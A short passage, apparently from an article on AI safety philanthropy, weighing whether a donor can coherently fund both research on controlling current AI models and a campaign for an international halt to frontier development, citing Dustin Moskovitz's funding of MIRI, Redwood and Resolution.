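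Funding several approaches makes less sense when one undoes another. If a donor paid for a campaign to halt frontier development and also invested in a new frontier developer, each dollar would partly cancel the other. Research on controlling today's models and a campaign for an international halt conflict less directly. The research is useful if the campaign fails, and the campaign can give researchers more time. The main risk, which critics of company-facing work have raised, is that better safeguards will make legislators feel a halt is unnecessary.

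Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Coefficient, already pays for both approaches. His $10 million gift to MIRI is about a twentieth of what Coefficient has promised to Resolution and Redwood. A single organisation could not easily combine the two, because Redwood, for example, would have had trouble getting OpenAI's cooperation while telling Congress to shut down the company's research.
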